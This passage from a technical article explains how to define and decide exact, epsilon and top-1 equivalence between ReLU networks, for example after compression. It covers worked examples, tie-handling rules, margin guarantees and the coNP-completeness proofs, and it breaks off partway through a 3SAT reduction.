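# Exact, epsilon and top-1 equivalence of neural networks, and the complete methods that decide them

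## ReLU networks and what it takes to decide a question about them

Neural network equivalence checking means deciding whether two networks behave the same way on every input from a given set. The question usually arises when one network is about to replace another. An engineer may prune a network (delete some of its weights or neurons), quantise it (store its numbers in fewer bits) or distil it (train a smaller network to reproduce its outputs), mostly so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Retraining on new data raises the same question, because changing the weights may change the behaviour.

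In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) call the trusted original the reference network R and its replacement the test network T. They note that most compression techniques lack a formal proof of correctness and rely on empirical evidence. A proof has to cover every point in an input region X, usually a box that sets lower and upper limits for each input. Such a proof is possible because of how the most common networks are built.

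### Layers, phases and linear pieces

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights and adds a constant, its bias, which gives a weighted sum s. A ReLU neuron, short for rectified linear unit, then outputs ReLU(s) = max(0, s). With m hidden layers, weight matrices Wₖ and bias vectors bₖ, the network computes

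h₀ = x,  hₖ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ) for k = 1, …, m,  y = Wₘ₊₁hₘ + bₘ₊₁.

The output layer has no ReLU, so the entries of y can be negative.

Two very small networks illustrate most of what follows. On X = [−1, 1], let R(x) = (ReLU(x), 0.5) and T(x) = (ReLU(x − 0.1), 0.5). Each has one input, one hidden neuron and two outputs, the second of which is constant. T differs from R only by a small error in the hidden neuron's bias.

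A ReLU neuron has two phases. It is active when it passes its sum through, and inactive when it outputs 0. (At s = 0 both descriptions fit, and they give the same output.) As x grows from −1 to 1, the two neurons of the pair switch on one after the other:

| Inputs | Neuron of R | Neuron of T | R(x) | T(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | inactive | inactive | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.1 | active | inactive | (x, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
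| 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | active | active | (x, 0.5) | (x − 0.1, 0.5) |

The fourth combination, with only T's neuron active, cannot occur because it would require both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.1. In every row, both networks are linear functions of x, where "linear" allows an added constant.

The same holds for any ReLU network. If we fix the phase of every neuron, the outputs of the first layer are linear in x, because the layer's sums are linear in x and each neuron either passes its sum on or outputs 0. The second layer forms weighted sums of these linear functions, which are also linear, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the output. The chosen phases are correct only for inputs that give every active neuron s ≥ 0 and every inactive neuron s ≤ 0. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality in x. Together with the limits of X, they define a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides.

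*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example with two hidden layers. The inputs are x₁ and x₂, and the three neurons of the first layer have the sums x₁, x₂ and −x₂. If their outputs are a, b and c, the second layer has the sums −a + b − c, b and c, and the network's output is the second layer's first output minus its second plus its third. If the first two neurons of each layer are active and the third is inactive, then x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0, and the first layer outputs x₁, x₂ and 0. The second layer's sums are then x₂ − x₁, x₂ and 0, and its first neuron is active only if x₂ > x₁. The network's output is therefore (x₂ − x₁) − x₂ = −x₁ on the whole wedge x₂ > x₁ > 0.

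A network with n hidden neurons has 2ⁿ possible assignments of phases, so it consists of at most 2ⁿ linear pieces. Often far fewer occur. The six neurons of the example allow 64 assignments, but inputs produce only seven of them. Geometry rules out some assignments. With two inputs, each neuron of the first layer switches phase along a line, and three lines divide a plane into at most seven parts, although three neurons have eight possible assignments. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this limit. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. The same survey describes a layer of four neurons that folds the interval [0, 1] into a zigzag with four segments. Each further layer folds every segment again, so L layers give 4ᴸ pieces, and ten layers with 40 neurons in all give more than a million.

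The work needed to decide a particular question depends on how many neurons can change phase within X. A neuron is stable on a region if it keeps one phase throughout, and unstable otherwise. On [−1, 1] the sum x − 0.1 ranges from −1.1 to 0.9, so T's neuron is unstable. On [0.2, 1] the neurons of both networks are stable, so the pair has a single linear piece. Stable neurons add little work because a method can replace each one with the constant 0 or its weighted sum, so only unstable neurons multiply the cases.

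### Logits and softmax

In a classifier each output belongs to one class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest output. The raw outputs yᵢ are the logits. Many classifiers add a last step, the softmax function, which turns logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

softmax(y)ᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ).

At x = 0.6, R has the logits 0.6 and 0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.525 and 0.475. Softmax is not piecewise linear, so the description above does not cover it. We can leave it out when comparing predicted classes, because the exponential function is increasing and the denominator is the same for all classes, so the highest logit always gives the highest probability. When comparing outputs for numerical closeness, it matters whether we use logits or probabilities. Adding 10 to both logits changes neither probability, so two networks can agree on every probability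 and still have very different logits.

### The limits of testing

The usual check on a compressed network is its accuracy on a test set. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, measured how much this check can miss by converting public models with the documented recipes of four software tools and comparing each prediction with the source model's. One conversion of the image classifier ResNet 50 to 8-bit integers lowered accuracy by 0.15 percentage points on 7,854 images but changed 4.07% of the predictions. It corrected 102 errors and introduced 114, so the effects on accuracy nearly cancelled. Roughly another hundred images moved from one wrong class to another, which does not affect accuracy.

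Language models show the same cancellation. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its baseline. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. Singh proposes a statistical test against a margin declared in advance. This is better than reporting two similar averages, but it only bounds the difference in average accuracy and doesn't establish whether the models agree on a particular input.

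Comparing predictions one by one is better than comparing accuracies. If two networks disagree on a fraction p of inputs, they agree on all of n independent samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Rane's image-classifier conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic throughout each reproduced all 7,854 predictions, so with 95% confidence each one's disagreement rate is below 0.04%. The rate may still be above zero, and the bound applies only to inputs that resemble the test images.

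Disagreement can also be far too rare to turn up. Take R from above and add a spike to its first output, so that R′(x) = (ReLU(x) + b(x), 0.5) with

b(x) = [ReLU(x + 0.5 + δ) − 2 ReLU(x + 0.5) + ReLU(x + 0.5 − δ)] / δ.

The function b is 0 up to x = −0.5 − δ, rises to 1 at x = −0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = −0.5 + δ and stays there because the three slopes 1, −2 and 1 cancel. At x = −0.5, R outputs (0, 0.5) and R′ outputs (1, 0.5), so their predicted classes differ too. With δ = 10⁻⁹, a uniform random sample from [−1, 1] hits the spike with probability 10⁻⁹, and a million samples all miss it with probability 99.9%.

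The weight of a billion in R′ is easy to notice, but nine further layers that each multiply by ten have the same effect with small weights. With many inputs, the region of disagreement can be tiny without being narrow in any direction. A box that spans half the range of each of 100 inputs fills only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of X. Whether trained networks contain such regions is an empirical question, but sampling cannot rule them out. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark on software in this context: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

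### Counterexamples, soundness and completeness

A claim about all inputs in X is false if any input in X violates it. Such an input is called a counterexample, and the methods that Bunel and colleagues compare all search for one. They use a variable for every input, neuron and output, and encode the conditions for a counterexample as constraints on these variables. If some assignment of values meets all the constraints, it contains a counterexample. If no assignment does, the claim is true, but proving this requires showing that none exists, not just failing to find one.

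A method is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a genuine counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. For example, random sampling that reports only the counterexamples it finds is sound because it never certifies anything, but it runs forever on a true claim.

Many fast methods are sound but incomplete because they use an over-approximation, a set that contains every value the network can produce and possibly others. Interval arithmetic is the simplest case. For x in [−1, 1], the first output of R lies in [0, 1] and that of T in [0, 0.9]. Subtracting the intervals puts the difference between −0.9 and 1, which is correct and proves that the outputs never differ by 2. The true difference always lies in [0, 0.1], but interval arithmetic cannot prove that it stays below 0.2. The subtraction treats the two outputs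 as independent, although both neurons receive the same x, so it allows impossible pairs such as 1 for R and 0 for T, which is a spurious counterexample. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network predictions, calls this kind of result a "don't know".

Complete methods can still use over-approximation to settle the easy cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the verifier nnenum as using several levels of approximation while remaining complete for ReLU networks.

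### Linear programming, MILP and SMT

Complete methods hand most of their work to general-purpose solvers, of which three kinds matter here.

Linear programming (LP) finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear equations and inequalities. LP algorithms are fast even with many thousands of variables. An LP solver can handle one linear piece of a network at a time. Where both neurons of the example pair are active, the solver would maximise x − (x − 0.1) subject to 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and return 0.1.

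Mixed integer linear programming (MILP) is linear programming in which some variables must be integers. A variable restricted to 0 and 1 can represent the phase of an unstable neuron, so one problem covers all the pieces. The solver first allows these variables to take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary LP. If the bounds from that LP do not answer the question, the solver splits into the cases 0 and 1.

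A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes a logical formula true. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver does the same for formulas that can contain arithmetic statements, such as "either s ≤ 0 and h = 0, or s ≥ 0 and h = s", which describes a ReLU neuron with output h. It either returns values that satisfy the formula or reports that none exist.

Without the ReLUs, the search for a counterexample would be a plain LP. With them it becomes NP-hard, as Bunel and colleagues point out.

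### NP, coNP and the price of a proof

A claim that two networks disagree is easier to check than a claim that they never disagree. Anyone can confirm a disagreement by running both networks on one input where they differ, but there is nothing comparable to show for equivalence. The annual competition for neural network verifiers therefore places the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation when two tools contradict each other. That tool must supply a counterexample that the organisers can run.

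Even this check has a limitation, because verifiers mostly reason about exact real numbers while computers run networks in rounded floating-point arithmetic, and the results can differ close to a boundary. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule for such cases. A counterexample now refutes another tool's proof only if it meets the specification with no tolerance when the organisers run the network.

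P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Is there an input on which these networks disagree?" is in NP, and the certificate is essentially such an input. The class coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a certificate. "Do these networks agree on all inputs?" is in coNP because a counterexample certifies the "no". The obvious way to prove a "yes" is to check the linear pieces one by one, and there may be 2ⁿ of them.

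A problem is coNP-complete if it is in coNP and every other coNP problem can be translated into it in polynomial time, which makes it as hard as any problem in the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP, which most researchers think is false, though this was still unproved in June 2026 (Computational Complexity, *Respect the P v NP Problem*, 2026). Short certificates for every "yes" answer would imply NP = coNP, which is also unlikely. Teuber and colleagues proved that one form of the equivalence question is coNP-complete.

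This describes the worst case. Teuber and colleagues mention a pair of small digit classifiers with 84 ReLU neurons between them. The pair could have up to 2⁸⁴, or about 2 × 10²⁵, linear pieces, and enumerating them all at a billion per second would take about 600 million years. An earlier MILP-based method nevertheless worked well on that pair.

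## Exact, epsilon and top-1 equivalence defined and compared

Two networks can count as equivalent if they give the same numbers, nearly the same numbers, or the same class. *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions* (Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz, 2020) defines all three kinds of equivalence for a reference network R and a test network T, and later work mostly uses these definitions with small changes. Throughout, R and T take the same inputs and have the same number of outputs, and output i means the same thing in both.

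### Equal and nearly equal outputs

R and T are exactly equivalent on X if

R(x) = T(x) for every x in X.

*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) calls exact equivalence "strict equivalence". It concerns only the outputs, so the weights may differ. For example, replacing ReLU(x) with ReLU(2x)/2 in the network R(x) = (ReLU(x), 0.5) gives an exactly equivalent network. R and T(x) = (ReLU(x − 0.1), 0.5) are not exactly equivalent on [−1, 1], because their first outputs at x = 1 are 1 and 0.9. They are exactly equivalent on [−1, 0], where both output (0, 0.5).

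Separately trained networks hardly ever meet this standard. As Kleine Büning and colleagues point out, training involves so much randomness that even two networks with the same layers and the same data end up with different weights. They therefore allow a tolerance. R and T are ε-equivalent on X if

‖R(x) − T(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X,

where the norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the vector of output differences. The outputs of the example pair differ by at most 0.1, a gap they reach at x = 0.1 and keep from there on. The pair is therefore 0.1-equivalent, but not ε-equivalent for any smaller ε.

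Some papers, including those of Teuber and colleagues and Eleftheriadis and colleagues, require the norm to be strictly less than ε. Under that definition, the example pair is not equivalent at ε = 0.1 but is equivalent at ε = 0.1001. The difference seldom matters in practice, but at ε = 0 the version with ≤ becomes exact equivalence, while no pair of networks can satisfy the strict version.

Each definition in this section states a condition on a single input and requires it to hold for every input in X. An equivalence that holds on two regions therefore holds on their union, so a method can split X and check the parts separately. An equivalence on X also holds on any region within X, and the result can depend on the region chosen. Kleine Büning and colleagues compared a handwritten-digit classifier with compressed versions of it. When they allowed every combination of pixel values, their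 solver found counterexamples within a minute in all cases. The one they show is not an image anyone would want classified, and they call such counterexamples negligible in practice. They then restricted X to regions around clusters of training images.

### Norms and the scale of the outputs

Three norms are common. For a vector of differences d = (d₁, …, dₙ),

‖d‖₁ = |d₁| + … + |dₙ|,  ‖d‖₂ = √(d₁² + … + dₙ²),  ‖d‖∞ = max |dᵢ|.

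If ten outputs each differ by 0.1, the L∞ norm is 0.1, the L2 norm about 0.32 and the L1 norm 1. In general

‖d‖∞ ≤ ‖d‖₂ ≤ ‖d‖₁ ≤ n‖d‖∞,

so for the same ε, L1 is the strictest norm and L∞ the most lenient. A proof of ε-equivalence in L∞ also gives a proof in L1, but with tolerance nε. All three norms coincide when only one output differs, as in the example pair, or when there is only one output. Complete methods mostly use L1 and L∞ because these are piecewise linear, like the networks themselves. Eleftheriadis and colleagues define the L2 version too, but their program does not support it.

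A tool may also check something narrower than the definition. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that the program NeuroDiff bounds the change in only one chosen output, usually that of the predicted class. Such a check on the second output of the example pair would give a gap of 0.

Whether a given ε is strict or loose depends on the scale of the outputs. If we multiply the outputs of both R and T by 10, their predictions stay the same, but the largest gap between their outputs grows from 0.1 to 1. Published experiments therefore use different tolerances. Teuber and colleagues used 0.05 for networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions and 1.0 for digit classifiers. Eleftheriadis and colleagues set thresholds of 5 in L1 and 10 in L∞ for their classifiers. They chose these values because the last layer does not put the outputs on a common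 scale.

For networks that keep a car in its lane, the same group used a threshold of 0.5. The only output is a steering angle between −1.04 and 1.04, representing −60 to 60 degrees, so 0.5 is about 29 degrees. The solver ran out of time on all three pairs of controllers. A proof would have been of little use anyway, because the new controller could still have steered up to about 29 degrees away from the old one.

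*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025), which proves that a neural network stays close to a model of a physical system, says that ε can come from the largest training error or from the requirements of the application. The training error covers only the inputs seen in training, so the true maximum may be higher and the proof may fail. Kleine Büning and colleagues suggest looking at successive counterexamples and judging whether a user would still accept the two outputs as equivalent. A real requirement, such as a permissible steering error, is the better choice where one exists.

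For classifiers, ε can bound the difference between two networks' logits or between their softmax probabilities. If no logit differs by more than ε, each probability differs by a factor of at most exp(2ε), which is about 1.22 for ε = 0.1. Networks with identical probabilities can still have logits any distance apart, because adding the same number c to every logit introduces a factor exp(c) that cancels in the softmax fraction. This shift c can vary with the input x. Comparing differences between logits removes the shift, because yᵢ − yⱼ = ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) depends only on the probabilities p.

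### The same class

For most classifiers the user cares about the predicted class more than the numbers behind it. R and T are top-1 equivalent on X if

argmaxᵢ R(x)ᵢ = argmaxᵢ T(x)ᵢ for every x in X,

where argmax stands for the index of the largest output. Kleine Büning and colleagues call this one-hot equivalence and Eleftheriadis and colleagues argmax equivalence. *CEG4N* (2022), a method for quantising networks, uses it as its criterion.

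In the example pair, R predicts class 1 when x is above 0.5, and T does so when x is above 0.6. Between these values, R predicts class 1 and T predicts class 2, so the pair is not top-1 equivalent, although it is 0.1-equivalent.

Two networks can also be top-1 equivalent when their outputs are far apart. Let S = 10·R, so that S(x) = (10 ReLU(x), 5). Multiplying all outputs by the same positive number keeps their order, so S and R are top-1 equivalent. But S(1) = (10, 5) and R(1) = (1, 0.5), so the outputs differ by up to 9 in L∞, and they differ by at least 4.5 at every input. Any larger factor would also preserve every class, so top-1 equivalence puts no limit on the difference between outputs. Teuber and colleagues described top-1 equivalence in 2021 as the more relaxed notion. It is weaker than exact equivalence, but neither it nor ε-equivalence implies the other.

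Trained networks show the same mismatch. Eleftheriadis and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise whether a string of ten bits contains three ones in a row, and compared networks with one hidden layer to networks with two. For the smallest pair, with ten hidden neurons in each network, the solver proved that the outputs never differ by more than 5 in L1, but it also found an input on which the predicted classes differ. A larger pair passed both checks without being exactly equivalent. Teuber and colleagues also found cases on digit classifiers where the ε-equivalence and top-1 equivalence results disagreed.

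Two further definitions depend on more than the top class. Kleine Büning and colleagues call T top-k equivalent to R if R's predicted class is always among the k highest outputs of T. This is meant to allow T's prediction to differ from R's, as long as it is still sensible. Eleftheriadis and colleagues define top-k argsort equivalence, which requires the k highest outputs of both networks to belong to the same classes in the same order. For example, the outputs (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) both rank class 2 first, class 1 second and class 3 last.

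Apart from ties, top-k equivalence and top-k argsort equivalence both reduce to top-1 equivalence at k = 1. As k grows, top-k equivalence becomes easier to satisfy, while top-k argsort equivalence becomes harder. Once k equals the number of classes, every pair of networks is top-k equivalent. Suppose R outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) at some input. A network that outputs (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) is top-2 equivalent to R at this input but not top-1 equivalent. A network that outputs (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) is top-1 equivalent to R at this input but not top-2 argsort equivalent.

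### Replacing a network more than once

Models in use are often updated several times, and an engineer may check each version only against the one before. What these checks imply about the first and last versions depends on the mathematical properties of the relation being checked. A relation is reflexive if it holds between every network and itself, symmetric if it holds from B to A whenever it holds from A to B, and transitive if it holds from A to C whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C. A relation with all three properties is an equivalence relation in the mathematical sense.

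Exact equivalence is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. ε-equivalence is reflexive, and it is symmetric because ‖R(x) − T(x)‖ = ‖T(x) − R(x)‖, but for ε > 0 it is not transitive. For example, among the networks (ReLU(x), 0.5), (ReLU(x − 0.1), 0.5) and (ReLU(x − 0.2), 0.5), each neighbouring pair is 0.1-equivalent, but the outer two are not, because their first outputs at x = 1 are 1 and 0.8.

The triangle inequality limits the drift. If R₀, R₁, …, Rₙ are successive versions and each is ε-equivalent to the one before, then for every x

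‖R₀(x) − Rₙ(x)‖ ≤ ‖R₀(x) − R₁(x)‖ + … + ‖Rₙ₋₁(x) − Rₙ(x)‖ ≤ nε.

Networks can reach this bound. If every update in the example shifts the neuron by another 0.1, the gap at x = 1 after n updates is 0.1n, for n up to ten. After six updates the network no longer predicts class 1 anywhere on X, although every update passed its check. An engineer who plans n updates can give each a tolerance of ε/n, or compare every new version with R₀ directly. The direct comparison is often better because errors may cancel, leaving the true drift much smaller than nε.

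Top-k equivalence with k above 1 lacks both symmetry and transitivity. Let three networks have these constant outputs:

| Network | Outputs | Classes from highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2, 1) | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | (2, 1, 3) | 3, 1, 2 |
| C | (1, 3, 2) | 2, 3, 1 |

B is top-2 equivalent to A because A's top class, class 1, ranks second in B. The reverse does not hold, because B's top class, class 3, ranks last in A. C is top-2 equivalent to B because class 3 ranks second in C, but class 1 ranks last in C. Two replacements that each make only a "sensible" error can therefore move the original top class to last place.

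Top-k argsort equivalence avoids this problem because it requires two rankings to be identical, and identity is transitive. The same argument applies to top-1 equivalence only if every input has exactly one predicted class.

### Ties

At x = 0.5 the example network R outputs (0.5, 0.5), so its predicted class is not determined. Published definitions handle such inputs differently.

Eleftheriadis and colleagues break ties in favor of the class with the lower index. (By this rule, the ranking for the outputs (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) is 2, 1, 3. The paper prints 1, 3, 2, apparently by mistake.) Every input then has exactly one top class, and two networks are top-1 equivalent if they assign the same class to every input. Top-1 equivalence defined this way is a true equivalence relation.

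Teuber and colleagues define top-1 equivalence without a tie-break. Let M_R(x) be the set of classes that share the highest output of the reference network R on input x, and define M_T(x) likewise for the other network T. They require every class in M_R(x) to be in M_T(x) too. This relation is transitive but not symmetric. A network that always outputs 0 for every class has every class in its set, so it is top-1 equivalent to any reference network. Extreme pruning could produce such a network by deleting all weights and biases of the output layer. Checking containment in both directions detects such a network, and the two-way condition is again an equivalence relation.

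The 2021 procedure of Teuber and colleagues is stricter at ties. It splits X by which output of R is highest, so a tied input falls into several pieces, and in each piece it requires T's output for that class to be strictly higher than the others. No network, including R itself, can meet this requirement at a tied input. The procedure is sound, but its requirement would not be reflexive if used as a definition.

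A further option is to ignore inputs where R has no unique maximum, as Kleine Büning and colleagues do in their definition of top-k equivalence. Otherwise a solver maximizing the violation could choose whichever of R's tied classes makes it largest. (Encoding this condition in a mixed integer program requires a small positive gap.) At k = 1, T passes if R's class has T's highest output, alone or tied. This relation is not transitive. Suppose A, B and C have the constant outputs (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). B passes against A because class 1 ties for B's highest output, and C passes against B because B ties on every input, so all inputs are ignored. But C fails against A because they disagree on every input. The relation is also not symmetric, since with three classes (0, 1, 1) fails against the reference (1, 0, 0), while (1, 0, 0) passes against (0, 1, 1). Kleine Büning and colleagues call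 one-hot equivalence both an equivalence relation and the k = 1 case of top-k equivalence. It is an equivalence relation if argmax always returns a single class, but then it is not quite the same as top-k equivalence at k = 1.

These networks are contrived. In trained networks, ties usually occur only on the thin boundaries between classes, and all these rules agree at every other input. A boundary can still decide the result when X ends on it. On X = [−1, 0.5], T always predicts class 2, and so does R except at x = 0.5, where it ties. With the fixed tie-break, R predicts class 1 there, so the pair fails, but it would pass if we swapped the class numbers. The containment rule fails T against R but passes R against T. If we ignore ties of the reference network, the pair passes.

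| Relation | Reflexive | Symmetric | Transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | yes | yes | yes |
| ε-equivalence, ε > 0 | yes | yes | no |
| Top-1, fixed tie-break | yes | yes | yes |
| Top-1, every maximum of R is a maximum of T | yes | no | yes |
| Top-1, ignoring inputs where R ties | yes | no | no |
| Top-k, k > 1 | yes | no | no |
| Top-k argsort, fixed tie-break | yes | yes | yes |

### When a small gap guarantees the same class

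Although ε-equivalence does not imply top-1 equivalence, it does preserve the class wherever R's decision is clear enough. Let j be R's predicted class at x, and let the margin m(x) be the difference between R's highest and second-highest outputs. Write r and t for the outputs of R and T, and d = r − t for their difference. For any other class i,

tⱼ − tᵢ = (rⱼ − rᵢ) − (dⱼ − dᵢ) ≥ m(x) − |dⱼ − dᵢ|.

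T also predicts j if the right-hand side is positive for every i. How large |dⱼ − dᵢ| can be depends on the norm. If the L∞ norm of d is at most ε, each of the two terms is at most ε in size, so their difference is at most 2ε. In L1 the sum |dⱼ| + |dᵢ| is itself at most ε. In L2 the worst case has the two errors equal in size and opposite in sign, each ε/√2, and their difference is √2·ε. The class is therefore safe wherever

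- m(x) > 2ε for L∞,
- m(x) > √2·ε for L2,
- m(x) > ε for L1.

A margin threshold below 2ε would not guarantee that R and T have the same top class. If R outputs (2ε, 0) and T outputs (ε, ε), the L∞ gap is ε and R's margin is exactly 2ε, but T has a tie.

The margin of the example network R is |ReLU(x) − 0.5|. With an L∞ tolerance of 0.1, the argument guarantees the same class for x below 0.3 and above 0.7. Since only one output differs, the pair is also 0.1-equivalent in L1, which extends the guarantee to x below 0.4 and above 0.6. The classes differ only between 0.5 and 0.6, so the L1 guarantee is exact on the upper side. On the lower side, it does not cover the inputs between 0.4 and 0.5, where the classes also agree, because a norm discards the sign of the error. T's first output is never higher than R's, so T cannot output class 1 where R does not.

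In deployment, T usually runs without R, so nobody knows R's margin for a new input. But ε-equivalence is symmetric, so the same argument works with the networks exchanged. Under L∞, if T's margin exceeds 2ε, R would have predicted the same class. A system can use T alone for these inputs and send those with smaller margins to R or to a person. In the example, it would send on the inputs with x from 0.4 to 0.8.

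If R is a softmax classifier and gives its predicted class probability p, every other class has probability at most 1 − p, so the margin between the logits is at least ln(p/(1 − p)). With the tolerance of 1.0 that Teuber and colleagues used for digits, agreement needs a margin above 2, which a probability above about 0.881 guarantees. They also define a confidence-based equivalence, which requires T to agree with R only where R's softmax probability is high enough. They use the relation between probability and margin to prove this equivalence.

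The margin argument can rarely prove top-1 equivalence on a whole region. The outputs of a ReLU network change continuously, so if R predicts more than one class on a connected region such as a box, its two largest outputs must be equal somewhere in that region. The margin is 0 there, so no positive ε is small enough for the argument to work. A proof of top-1 equivalence across a class boundary has to compare the order of the outputs directly.

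### What carries over from R to T

Teuber and colleagues recommend ε-equivalence for regression, where the output is a quantity, and top-1 equivalence for classification. The reason lies in what a user can conclude about T after testing or verifying R.

Exact equivalence transfers everything that depends on the outputs, including accuracy, confidence and any safety property on X. ε-equivalence transfers numerical bounds with a slack of ε, so if an output of R never exceeds 1 on X, the same output of T never exceeds 1 + ε. This suits regression and control, provided that the original bound leaves room for the slack. A controller's output also changes its next input. If R and T steer identical cars from the same starting point, the cars are in slightly different positions after the first step, and the gap between their paths can grow well beyond ε. To bound that gap, an engineer also has to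 analyse how the car responds to steering errors.

If T is top-1 equivalent to R on X, the two networks share every property that depends only on the predicted class. T has the same accuracy as R on every labelled set of inputs from X, and makes the same errors. If R gives one class to all small distortions of an image, and these distortions lie in X, T gives them the same class. The networks' confidence can still differ. On [−1, 1], the example network R never gives a class a probability above about 0.62, while S = 10·R reaches 0.993. A system that refers every case with a probability below 0.9 to a person would refer all cases with R, but only those with x between about 0.28 and 0.72 with S, although the two networks always predict the same class. Users who rely on such a threshold also need the probabilities to be close.

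Top-k equivalence suits a system that shows a person a shortlist. Whenever R is right, the correct class is among T's top k classes, so T's shortlist contains the correct class at least as often as R is right. If the order of the alternatives matters, for instance because the system tries the second choice when the first fails, top-k argsort equivalence is appropriate.

Guarantees can also transfer from T to R. Kleine Büning and colleagues propose compressing a large network, proving the small one equivalent, and then running many computationally demanding verification tasks on the small one. If the definition of equivalence is asymmetric, a guarantee may transfer in only one direction. Under the containment rule, a class that never has the highest output in T never has the highest output in R either. The reverse does not hold, because T may have extra ties.

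A user may not need full equivalence if only one property matters. *MUC-G4* (2025) checks whether a specification that holds for the original network still holds for the compressed one, and reuses conflicts the solver found in the original network's proof to shorten the second proof. This check can succeed even when the networks are not equivalent in any useful sense, but it covers only the properties in the specification.

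Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, object that ε-equivalence is too strict in another way, because a single rare input can break it. They add that a pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish a network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%. Their alternative requires the gap to stay within ε on at least a share γ of X, measured by volume. With ε = 0.05, the example pair satisfies this for γ up to 0.525, since the gap exceeds 0.05 wherever x is above 0.05. The measure is useful for comparing two compressed networks, but volume doesn't measure how often inputs occur in use or how much they matter. R′, which has a spike of height 1 on a billionth of X, would pass with γ = 0.999999. The strict definition is the right one when a single wrong output can cause an accident, or when an attacker can choose the input.

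## Why deciding equivalence is coNP-complete

For ReLU networks, exact equivalence, ε-equivalence and top-1 equivalence are all coNP-complete. Proving this requires showing that every counterexample has a short certificate, which puts the search for counterexamples in NP. It also requires translating a known hard problem into a pair of networks that disagree exactly when that problem has a solution. Researchers first took both steps for a simpler question about a single network, and the proofs for two networks build on that work.

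### One network with linear constraints

Given a ReLU network N and two lists of linear inequalities, C₁x ≤ b₁ on the input and C₂y ≤ b₂ on the output, the problem is to decide whether some input x satisfies the first list and has an output y = N(x) that satisfies the second. If the output constraints describe dangerous outputs, a solution is an input that makes the network fail. For N(x) = ReLU(x) with the constraints x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.5, the solutions are the inputs from 0.5 to 1.

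Katz and colleagues stated in their 2017 paper on the SMT solver Reluplex that this problem is NP-complete. The statement is true, but their proof had gaps, which Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange closed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and, at greater length, in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

One gap was in the proof of membership in NP. Katz and colleagues used the solution x as its own certificate, since anyone can run the network on x and check the constraints. This takes polynomial time only if x is short to write down. The entries of x are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, so the proof must also show that every solvable problem has a solution with few digits, but the 2017 paper does not show this.

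Sälzer and Lange instead use the phases of the neurons as the certificate, which takes one bit per ReLU neuron. Fixing the phases makes the network linear, so finding a solution becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. In the example, the certificate "active" gives the constraints x ≥ 0, y = x, x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.5, which x = 0.7 satisfies. The certificate "inactive" gives x ≤ 0, y = 0 and y ≥ 0.5, which cannot all hold, so it doesn't show that a solution exists.

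This argument also shows why the original certificate is valid. If an LP with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the LP, so a short input exists whenever any solution does. The argument also implies that an algorithm can decide the problem in polynomial time for networks with at most a constant number of ReLU neurons, by trying every assignment of phases.

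The other gap was in the proof of NP-hardness, which starts from 3SAT. A 3SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. Deciding whether some assignment makes the whole formula true is a standard NP-complete problem. The network has one input per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false, and evaluates the formula with small groups of neurons called gadgets:

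Not(u) = 1 − u,  Or(u₁, u₂, u₃) = 1 − ReLU(1 − u₁ − u₂ − u₃),  And(u₁, …, u_q) = u₁ + … + u_q.

If all inputs are 0 or 1, the And gadget outputs q, the number of clauses, exactly when every clause is true. Linear constraints alone cannot restrict the inputs this way, because if they allow both 0 and 1 they also allow everything in between. Without the restriction, every formula would look satisfiable. If every input is 0.5, so is every literal, so the three literals in each clause add up to 1.5 and each Or gadget outputs 1.

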